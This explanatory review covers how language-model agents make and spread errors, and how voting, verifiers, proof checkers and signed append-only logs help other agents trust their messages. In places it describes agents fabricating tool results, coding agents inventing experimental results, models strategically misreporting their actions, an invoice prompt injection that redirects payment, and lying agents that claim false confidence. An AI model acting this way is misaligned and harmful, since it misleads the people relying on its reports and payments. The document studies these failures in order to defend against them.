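# Detecting Errors and Establishing Trust Among Language-Model Agents

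## How language-model agents make errors and pass them on

A language-model agent is a language model that has a task, instructions, tools and often a memory, and that acts over several steps instead of answering once. The tools might be a web search, a company database or a program that runs code. Several agents that exchange messages or work products to complete a task form a multi-agent system. Most of what passes between them is ordinary text, and a wrong sentence usually looks like a right one. An agent that receives a wrong sentence may build on it, and the next agent may build on that. Research on error detection and trust among agents is about how a receiving agent, or the people who run the system, can tell good messages from bad ones.

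### A small example

Suppose a firm uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The first reads each invoice and records the supplier, amount and due date. The second looks up the bank balance and delivery records. The third writes the payment order. This arrangement is a chain, because each agent starts from the previous agent's output. The firm could instead use a coordinator, an agent that splits the job, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. Or it could hold a debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Workers can also run in parallel without communicating, and a program then combines their outputs.

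Before a payment goes out, the firm will probably want a verifier, which is an agent, program or person that accepts or rejects another agent's output. If 10 of 100 payment orders are wrong and the verifier accepts 2 of those 10, its false-accept rate is 20%. If it rejects 9 of the 90 correct orders, its false-reject rate is 10%. Judging a verifier requires both rates, since one that accepts every order has a false-reject rate of zero.

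The information an agent's verdict provides depends on how much work it covers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) uses the example of a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, in which the third step wrongly turns 2k + 2j into 2(k + j + 1). One agent judges each step, and further checks test whether groups of steps hold together. A passing check clears every step in its group, but a failing check locates the flaw only if the agents already know that the other steps in the group are sound. The theory covers silent agents and lost messages, but it assumes that every verdict that arrives is correct, so it does not address the harder problem of confidently wrong messages.

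### How small error rates add up

If a task needs L steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never caught, the whole task succeeds with probability p to the power L. When each step is right 98% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 82% of the time, a fifty-step task about 36%, and a hundred-step task about 13%.

A verifier after each step makes the whole sequence considerably more likely to succeed. Suppose it catches nine errors in ten, never rejects correct work, and triggers one retry that is as reliable as the first attempt. The chance that a step stays wrong then falls from 2% to 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.24%, and all ten steps succeed about 98% of the time.

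Both calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake on an item doesn't make another agent's mistake on that item more likely. If two agents each misread 10% of invoices and their errors are independent, both will misread about 1% of them. If smudged scans cause both agents' errors, they may both misread the full 10%, and a second reading of a smudged scan will help little. Errors that fall on the same items more often than independence predicts are called correlated errors.

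An agent can also become more likely to fail as a run goes on. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step, while its context (the text it must keep in view) grows. In their illustrative figures, the agent's failure rate per step reaches about 5% by the twenty-second transaction and 19% by the hundredth. A fresh agent starting from a short summary fails on only about 1% of steps, but each summary loses some information, which they call the handoff tax. By their formulas, a single agent completes fifty transactions without error about 5.5% of the time, and a chain that hands over after every transaction does so about 22% of the time. In their test of a real ledger task on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, a chain with five steps per agent beat a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. So dividing work among agents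 can be worthwhile even though each handover may lose or distort information.

Real runs can go worse or better than the simple formula predicts. Anchan and Sen cite evidence that errors already in an agent's context make further errors more likely. But some errors do no harm, and agents correct others in later steps.

### Where a wrong message comes from

The simplest kind of error is an honest mistake. For example, the invoice agent has the right document but writes $7,850 instead of $1,850.

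An agent can also misreport what a tool returned. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool and then gave it an unusable result. In one example, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns the status "ok" with a garbled value. An honest agent reports that the value is unreadable. They count a response as dishonest if it invents a balance, presents the garbled value as the balance, or blames a restriction that does not exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly old and light model, responded dishonestly in 14.1% of 688 cases. The rate was zero when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% when it reported success with the value blacked out. Adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Since one instruction prevented most of these failures,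 they seem to result more from missing instructions than from any settled tendency to deceive.

The software that runs an agent can contribute to its errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of wrong runs across 13 models. In 462 of the 469 wrong runs of proprietary models that contained no tool call, the model wrote its tool request and final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before running the tool. Agents' reports of longer work can also be unreliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which deals with research agents, cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

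An agent can also pass on a falsehood by accurately reporting the output of a tool that is broken or out of date. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, but some of these reports were correct because the test environments produce errors of their own. Telling the agents to check each result made no measurable difference. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) locates such faults along the whole path from agent to tool. For example, if the software in between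 drops the note on which organism a finding applies to, the answer can be wrong even though every component works.

Outsiders can supply the wrong text as well. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction, in tiny print, to send payment to a new account. An agent reading the invoice may obey, because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel. This attack is called prompt injection. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, treats injection and hallucination as separate causes but links both to some of the same symptoms, such as an agent drifting from its task. An operator therefore cannot tell from such a symptom alone whether there is an attacker.

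Finally, an agent may deliberately state something false. *Beyond fabrication* cites 2023 experiments by Scheurer and colleagues in which language models strategically misreported their own actions under pressure. To plan for the worst case, engineers of distributed systems use the concept of a Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way, including lying and colluding.

These causes need different remedies. A second agent that rereads the invoice may well catch the $7,850 error, but it will not catch a stale bank balance if it fetches the balance from the same tool.

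### How the next agent takes it up

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, measured how often a message from one agent turns another agent's correct answer into a wrong one. They tested five receiving models on five sets of questions. The receiver had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database layout, and answered with and without the message. In the 2,667 cases where the receiver could answer correctly on its own, the message turned the answer wrong 297 times (11.1%). The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 reversals they audited, the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message did not eliminate the problem.

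When the sender was right, deleting its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points, so ignoring all messages is not a good fix. Better senders made fewer errors, but receivers were no better at spotting the errors that remained. The receivers were models such as gpt-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

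An error spreads over several rounds if agents pick it up faster than they drop it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes this with a model from epidemiology. In its early phase, an error grows if βρ > δ, where β is the chance per round that an agent takes up a false statement from a neighbor, δ is the rate at which agents discard it, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, ρ is 2. If β is 30%, agents in this network must discard false statements at a rate of at least 60% per round to stop the error from growing.

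Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, suggest that one can measure this tendency agent by agent. In six arrangements, they ran the same tasks with and without a planted error, recorded how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, and combined those local responses to predict the effect on the final output. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

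A group of agents can also develop preferences that none of its members has alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play a naming game, in which pairs drawn from a larger population chose between two words and were rewarded for matching. Populations developed strong preferences that single agents lacked, and sometimes reversed the preference that single agents had. With one pair of words, agents running on Llama 3.1 switched only when the group had six or more members. The game has no correct answer, so this is evidence about bias rather than error, but it means that testing each agent separately can miss how the group will behave.

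### What studies of failing systems found

Much of this research uses MAST, a taxonomy of failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six expert annotators examined runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The failures fall into three groups. The first is specification failures, such as disobeying a task's constraints. The second is misalignment between agents, which covers withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, or acting against one's own stated reasoning. The third is missing or inadequate checks and runs that stop at the wrong time. According to Kraishan's summary, most of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the underlying model.

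*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples of errors among agents that assigned probabilities to market questions. In one, a chain of agents settled on a confident probability because no later stage checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In the other, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view.

A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can describe failures well but cannot show how often the same behavior occurs in successful runs. Ignoring another agent, for example, is sometimes right, as the 297 reversals above suggest.

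The largest controlled comparison of agent arrangements is Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested a single agent and four multi-agent arrangements on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same across 260 configurations. The third column below is derived from its success rates.

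| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Wrong answers relative to a single agent | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debate among peers | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator with workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus peer contact | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text that agents generate during a run, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of wrong answers at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their pooled success rates imply an even lower ratio for most arrangements. Once they controlled for other features of coordination, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success.

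The independent workers also had an unusually poor setup. A program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so their result is not evidence against voting. A coordinator that cross-checks its workers did reduce some errors. Omissions of earlier information fell to 8.3%, from 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. This seems slightly at odds with *From Spark to Fire*, where errors spread quickly through hubs. The most likely explanation is that hubs spread errors unless they check what they relay.

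Results also varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. The coordinator raised success by 80.8% on financial analysis, which splits naturally into parts, and lowered it by 50.3% on a planning game in which each move depends on the last.

### Two questions about every message

An agent that receives a message must judge both whether the message is correct and whether it can rely on the sender. These judgments can differ, since an agent with no record of errors may pass on an outdated bank balance, and an unknown agent may send a valid proof. In an experiment by Gong and colleagues, models made little use of information about the sender. They followed wrong messages about equally often whether the messages were labeled as coming from a teammate, labeled as unverified tool output, or not labeled at all.

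There are three proposed remedies. Several agents can check each answer, in the hope that they will rarely all make the same mistake. Agents can attach cryptographic records to their messages and actions, so that others can later establish who sent what. Someone can also keep reputation scores for long-lived agents, so that others can use their past conduct to decide how much to rely on them.

Cryptographic records use two tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if any byte of the data changes. An invoice for $1,850 therefore has a different hash from the same invoice altered to $1,860. A digital signature is a value made with a secret key, and it shows that the key's holder signed exactly that data. If the lookup agent signs "balance $4,200", the payment agent can use the matching public key to confirm that the figure did not change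 on the way. The signature would still be valid if the bank's interface had returned last week's balance, so it does not show that the figure is correct.

One party can inflate a reputation score by opening fifty accounts that pose as separate agents and having forty-nine of them praise the fiftieth. The fifty accounts, called Sybil identities, can also outvote ten honest agents.

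## The case for having several agents check each answer

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that each fail with some fixed probability. He proposed redundancy, in which several parts do the same job and the machine uses the majority result. Engineers now use related methods in computer memory and communication to correct bits that regularly flip, without users noticing.

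Advocates of redundancy treat a language model like any other unreliable component. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the agent-software company Lyzr, argue in *The Six Sigma Agent* that designers should assume individual model calls will fail and build systems that tolerate the failures. They consider better models alone a slow way to make long tasks reliable. A model that is right on 99.9% of steps still fails almost 10% of 100-step workflows.

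*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) identifies von Neumann's problem in many other settings, such as a research group or a compiler with its test suite, and works out the mathematics of the main ways to combine unreliable problem-solvers. In the two most relevant here, either several agents answer the same question and vote, or several verifiers check one answer and must all accept it.

### Voting

Suppose three agents each judge whether an invoice is genuine. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.8, the total is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. With five such agents, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%.

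Under the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time. It approaches zero if each is right less than half the time. With agents that are right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote among nine only 27%.

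The reason is that the share of correct votes settles near p as the number of voters n increases. A majority can be wrong only if that share falls at least p − ½ below its average. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of this is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). The error therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of voters, but very slowly when voters are barely better than chance. For voters who are right 55% of the time, the bound guarantees an error of at most one in a thousand with about 1,400 votes, though about 950 are actually enough.

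When there are more than two possible answers, the most popular one can be right even if most agents are wrong. If 40% of answers are correct and the rest are split equally among three wrong ones, the correct answer leads each rival by 20 percentage points and will nearly always win a large enough vote. Voting works badly when many agents make the same mistake, because that wrong answer can then outnumber the correct one.

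Patel and colleagues split an agent workflow into small actions, have several models perform each one, group the outputs by meaning and choose the largest group. If each model errs on 5% of actions, a majority of five independent models errs on about 0.1%. When a vote is close, the system collects more answers, up to thirteen. They report 3.4 errors per million actions in three business uses and call this a 14,700-fold improvement, which is the ratio of 5% to 3.4 per million. Their argument that the errors are independent relies mainly on the models' different random seeds, which is weak support because a new seed does not change what a model has learned.

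Results on ordinary benchmarks support voting. In a 2023 study cited by Patel and colleagues, Wang and colleagues sampled many solutions from one model and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

### Checking in series

Suppose a firm has 200 draft payment orders, half of them correct, and a verifier accepts every correct order and 30% of the wrong ones. All 100 correct orders pass, along with 30 wrong ones. A second such verifier, whose errors are independent of the first's, reduces the number of wrong orders to 9. After five such verifiers, an average of 0.24 wrong orders remain for every 100 correct ones, so 99.8% of the accepted orders are correct.

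The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that an answer is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. Let β be the verifier's true-accept rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, and let α be its false-accept rate. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the odds by β/α. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after k checks = log-odds before + k × ln(β/α)

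Aksu calls this the Odds Law. In the payment example, the odds start at 1, so the log-odds start at zero. Each check adds ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20, so five checks add 6.02, giving odds of about 411 to 1. The second case in the table is Aksu's own example, in which the verifiers also reject some correct answers.

| Checks passed | Half correct at first, β = 1, α = 0.3 | 55% correct at first, β = 0.8, α = 0.2 |
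|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Very high reliability therefore takes only a few more checks than moderate reliability. When β/α is 4, every 1.7 additional checks cut the remaining error by about a factor of ten. Even a weak verifier helps if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A verifier that accepts wrong answers more often also helps if the system reverses its verdicts, so a verifier is useless only if it accepts both equally often.

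The percentages in the table describe the answers that pass, and false rejections do not lower them as long as β stays above α. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) points out that a system that keeps generating answers until one passes returns only answers that passed, so rejecting a correct answer adds time but does not reduce accuracy. The added time can be considerable, since a correct answer in Aksu's example gets past all five verifiers only 33% of the time. If the same five verifiers took a majority vote instead, they would keep 94% of correct answers, but if half of the candidate answers were correct, only 94% of the accepted ones would be correct. A unanimous rule therefore suits tasks where a wrong answer does serious harm and another attempt takes little time.

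Aksu also compares serial checking with voting. If answers start out right 55% of the time, five checks bring the error below one in a thousand. This takes about 33 model calls, including rejected attempts, while Hoeffding's bound requires 1,400 votes. The comparison favors checking partly because the verifiers are right 80% of the time and the voters only 55%. It holds for tasks where a good answer is easier to recognize than to produce. Many tasks are like this, including most puzzles and much of programming, but it is less clear whether tasks such as market forecasting are.

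A companion work, *Maestro Order* (2026), simulates such chains of verifiers, and its results match the Odds Law to within 0.004. Three verifiers with a β/α of 8 raise reliability from 55% to 99.8%, while verifiers with a β/α of 2 need nine checks to do the same. The simulated verifiers err independently by design, so the match confirms the algebra and the software but does not show how real models behave. The Odds Law requires the verifiers' errors to be independent of each other, given whether the answer is correct, and language models often break this condition by making the same mistakes.

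Serial checking also makes it safer to divide a problem into parts. In another of Aksu's examples, an agent splits a problem into three subproblems, splits each of those into three, and so on for four levels, which gives 121 pieces of work. Agents solve each of the smallest pieces correctly 55% of the time and, when all three parts are correct, combine them correctly 90% of the time. Without checks, the chance of a correct result is 15% after one level of combining and 0.3% after two. With seven checks on each piece, at a β/α of 4, the final answer is correct at least 99% of the time.

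### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best demonstration of redundancy so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks to the third of three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that tried to write out the whole solution succeeded reliably only with up to five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

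Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a new agent. The agent received only the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next move. It returned its move and the resulting position, and the next agent started from there. All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model.

For each move, the system collected answers until one of them had three more votes than any other. The general form of this rule requires a lead of k votes. If an agent is right with probability p and all wrong agents give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

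1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is the Odds Law in another form. Each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p) and each vote for its rival divides them by the same amount, so the odds depend only on the lead. Stopping at a fixed lead also saves votes, because voting on easy questions ends early. When agents are right 80% of the time, waiting for a lead of three gives 98.5% accuracy after an average of about five votes, compared with 98.0% for a fixed panel of nine.

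Over a million moves, a small increase in k, the lead in votes an answer needs to win, greatly improves the chance of a perfect run. Suppose agents get one move in a thousand wrong, roughly the rate in the experiment. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task of a billion moves needs only a slightly larger k.

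Voting requires each agent to take small steps. If each agent had to produce a long series of moves, two agents would rarely produce the same one, and no answer would collect enough votes. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

The system also discarded suspicious answers before counting them, meaning any that were longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or in the wrong format, and asked for replacements. About 10% of responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long response, the agent treated a disk that lay under another as free to move. It then found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

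Long or badly formatted responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them helped because they tended to occur on the same moves. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two such moves at most. There were many more when the system accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding both kinds reduced the number.

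With these rules, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most moves needed only three votes, but one needed 18. On that move, some agents read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and so chose the wrong disk. Two of the wrong answers contained the same bad move but different resulting positions, so the system counted them separately.

Several features of the task made this possible. Every move has exactly one correct answer under the given strategy, so a program can compare votes by exact match. An agent needs to know only the current position and the last move. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and choose k before the main run. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times.

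Perhaps most importantly, the agents did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having an insight from carrying out a plan, and they tested only whether agents could carry out a plan. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the Towers of Hanoi, but the experiment shows that errors need not build up over a very long task if someone can divide it into steps that a model usually gets right. Many office procedures may be like this, but writing a legal argument or diagnosing an unfamiliar fault probably isn't. In a more general version, agents also voted on how to divide the problem. They multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit multiplications right. This is encouraging, but still far from open-ended work.

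### Agreement when some agents lie

All of these calculations assume that a trusted program collects and counts the votes. With such a program, a group of 2f + 1 agents can outvote f wrong agents among them, so three agents are enough to tolerate one wrong agent. Patel and colleagues rely on this number and assume that models make errors without malice. Without a trusted counter, the agents have to reach a decision by exchanging messages, and a dishonest agent can send different messages to different agents. Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting all honest agents to commit to the same value despite this. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced it in 1982 with a story about generals who must coordinate an attack even though some of them are traitors.

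By a standard result, tolerating f Byzantine participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total. For example, suppose three agents must decide whether to pay an invoice or hold it. Ana and Ben are honest, and Cal is not. Cal might never reply, so the agents can't wait for all three votes and must act on two matching ones. Ana votes to pay, Ben votes to hold, and Cal tells each of them that he agrees. Ana then has two votes to pay and Ben has two to hold, so they commit to opposite decisions.

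With a fourth agent, the rule can require three matching votes. For both decisions to get three votes out of four agents, at least two agents would have to vote both ways, and only Cal would do that. More generally, if up to f of n agents may be liars, a decision must be possible with n − f votes, because the liars may stay silent. Any two groups of n − f agents share at least n − 2f members. At least one of these shared members must be honest, so n − 2f must be greater than f, and n must be at least 3f + 1. Tolerating two liars therefore takes seven agents, compared with five when a trusted program counts the votes.

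Xu and Ounis (2026) state in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that this bound applies to protocols that make no random choices, on networks where messages may be delayed for an unpredictable time. They also note that classical protocols agree on values that are identical byte for byte, whereas language models word the same conclusion in many ways. Classical protocols therefore suit short verdicts such as "pay" or "hold", but agreeing on the meaning of a paragraph is much harder. In either case, the protocol guarantees that honest agents will agree, not that they will be right. If every honest agent misreads a smudged invoice in the same way, they will all commit to the wrong amount.

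*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language-model agents, weighting votes by confidence. In its method, CP-WBFT, each agent first adopts a neighbor's answer if that neighbor is more confident. The system then selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, breaking ties by number of supporters. The confidence score is either a number the agent writes next to its answer or the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

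With the classifier, the method chose the right answer every time on both math and safety questions, even when six of the seven agents were "Byzantine". These agents were only weaker models answering as well as they could, so the result does not disprove the one-third limit. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per subject and chose questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker model often got wrong. With written confidence scores, the method still did well in math but was right on only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. The experiment shows that confidence can help pick out a competent agent among less competent ones, but it provides little evidence about agents that lie.

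*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested dishonest agents that gave bad answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. In one test on competition math, three of these agents worked with four good agents running on GPT-5.6-sol, each of which solved every problem when working alone. The agents exchanged messages under CP-WBFT, a rule that favors the most confident answer and so gives control to whichever agents claim the most confidence. Afterward, the good agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10%.

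Lee and colleagues' alternative ignores what senders say about themselves. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards the lowest-scoring ones that fall below its own answer, up to a set number, and then revises its answer using the rest. In the same test, the good agents kept 93% accuracy, rather than 10%. But a simple vote among the seven original answers would have scored 100%, because the four good agents all started with the right one. The method is more useful when honest agents differ in ability. On a set of other math problems, it let weaker agents learn from stronger ones with little harm to the stronger ones. An overconfident agent can still reject good advice, and the tests covered only one kind of lie.

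### Checkers that are programs

In the Odds Law, how strongly an acceptance supports an answer depends on the ratio of true accepts to false accepts. If a verifier's false-accept rate is zero, it never accepts a wrong answer, so a single acceptance shows that the answer is correct. Some programs come close to a rate of zero. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its programming language, a test suite runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones, and a proof checker examines every step of a mathematical proof.

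With such a checker, there is no need to trust whoever produced the answer. An agent that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts is still useful, because the checker will reject the other 999. This holds even if the failures are correlated or the agent is dishonest. Adding more agents makes success more likely or faster, but the accuracy of the accepted answers depends only on the checker.

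Even a simple rule checker can help a lot. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had two agents sort objects into bins when each agent had only some of the rules for sorting them. At every turn, an agent proposed four actions, and a program chose the first that was physically possible, did not repeat earlier messages and fitted the rules the agent had or could infer. With GPT-4o, the checker raised the pair's success rate from 51% to 80%. It changed about 17% of the agents' actions, without any training or access to the solution.

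Proof checkers are stricter. In the proof language Lean, both the theorem and its proof are written as code, and a small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite Hilbert, a system of four cooperating roles built around Lean, which solved 99.2% of miniF2F, a set of competition math problems. The kernel may run out of time before finishing a check, but in their model it never certifies a wrong step.

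In autumn 2026, AI systems used the same approach on problems that mathematicians had not solved. In October, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that it came with a machine-checked Lean proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant, cannot be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says that both proofs have Lean versions. Readers don't need to trust the model that wrote a proof if Lean has checked it. Otherwise, experts would have had to check every line of these arguments, and a panel of AI reviewers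 might have missed the same subtle gap.

Anyone relying on a Lean proof needs to know that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. For example, a formal theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even needs a definition of "even". If that definition mistakenly counted every whole number as even, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Checking the definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but someone who understands the subject has to do it.

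The same limit is more serious for test suites, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. As Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik note, a program can pass a fixed set of tests and still be wrong. Rules can also leave out something that people want. In Peng and colleagues' study, people whose agent partners could not communicate needed about as many steps as people whose partners could, but they found their partners more confusing. The checker had no rule about whether a human partner could follow what was happening.

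The firm that pays suppliers could have a program check that each payment order corresponds to an invoice, that the amounts match and that the account is on an approved list. This would catch the misread $7,850 every time, provided that the program takes the amount from the supplier's original data and not from the agent that misread it. But the program would approve a second payment for the same invoice unless someone had added a rule against it.

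## The case for signed records of what agents did

A program can compare a payment order with an invoice because it has both, but many messages between agents concern past events that the receiver did not see. One agent may tell another that the tests passed, that a manager approved a refund, or that the bank reported a balance of $4,200. Asking more agents helps little if none of them saw the event either. Advocates of signed records argue that the receiver should rely on a record that the sender could not have written.

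A sender's signature ties a message to the sender but is not a record of what the sender did. Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM* that the sender is the party in doubt, and a lying agent can sign its own lie. Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* that no method can always determine from a signed message alone whether it is true, since the same signed message could be true in one possible world and false in another.

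### Who should write the record

One candidate is the software that runs the agent. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has this software carry out each tool call and create a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The software authenticates the receipt with a secret key that the language model cannot read. If the model reports an email search that never took place, no valid receipt for it exists. This would expose many of the invented tool results described earlier. But only a holder of the same secret key can check Basu's receipts, so they are of little use to an agent at another company.

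The company that operates the agent might also tamper with the records. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) therefore proposes that the service the agent calls should sign them. When an agent calls a bank's interface, for example, the bank signs a receipt of what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner can then reconstruct what happened without trusting the agent or its operator. However, every bank, shop and database would have to take part. Ghosh's protocol avoids this by having a separate service, outside the agent's control, record the agent's calls.

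### How an append-only log works

Signing each record doesn't stop someone from deleting it or replacing it with another signed record. A Merkle log makes these changes detectable. Browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

Suppose a log has eight records. The log's operator hashes each record, then joins the hashes in neighboring pairs and hashes each pair, which turns eight hashes into four. Repeating the step gives two hashes and then one, called the root. A change to any record changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of records, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

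To show that record 3 is in the log, an agent sends the record and three hashes:

1. The receiver hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4.
2. It combines that result with the hash that covers records 1 and 2.
3. It combines that result with the hash that covers records 5 to 8, and compares the outcome with the signed root.

If the two match, record 3 was in the log when the operator signed the checkpoint. To pass off a different record, someone would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with modern hash functions. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. Each additional hash doubles the size of the log a proof can handle, so a proof for a log of n records needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For one million records, that is 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes.

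A similar short proof shows that the log only gained records between an older checkpoint and a newer one. A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people. To prevent this, outside witnesses can add their signatures to a checkpoint, but only if it is consistent with every earlier one they have seen.

Alpay and Alpay note that a log may be missing events that no one recorded. Having many entries also doesn't mean having much evidence, since five summaries of one observation still have a single evidence root.

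### Proof-Carrying Messages: a refund

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), combines a Merkle log with rules about what the log's records can prove. In the main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A also claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that A fetched the order from the company's server. Any of these claims could be false if a prompt injection has taken control of A.

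Under PCM, A has no signing keys. A separate service, the signer, holds the keys and keeps the log, ideally on a different machine. A must submit each tool call to the signer, which applies the company's policy, asks a person for approval if required, and records the decision. Important calls then run in a separate program, the executor, which reports the result directly to the signer. The signer marks these results as attested. If A runs a tool itself and reports the result, the signer marks it as self-reported. The mark depends on who delivered the result, so A cannot change it by writing "attested" in its report.

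When A is ready to ask for the refund, it writes the message and attaches the relevant records with their inclusion proofs. The signer adds the time and a one-time number, which prevents anyone from reusing the message later, and signs the message on A's behalf. B can check everything offline with the signer's public key. It gives each claim one of three verdicts:

- **Proven:** an attested record, or one that the signer itself wrote, shows what the claim states.
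- **Unproven:** there is no evidence, or only A's own report, or the evidence shows less than the claim. For example, a record of an attempt to reach a server does not show that the attempt succeeded.
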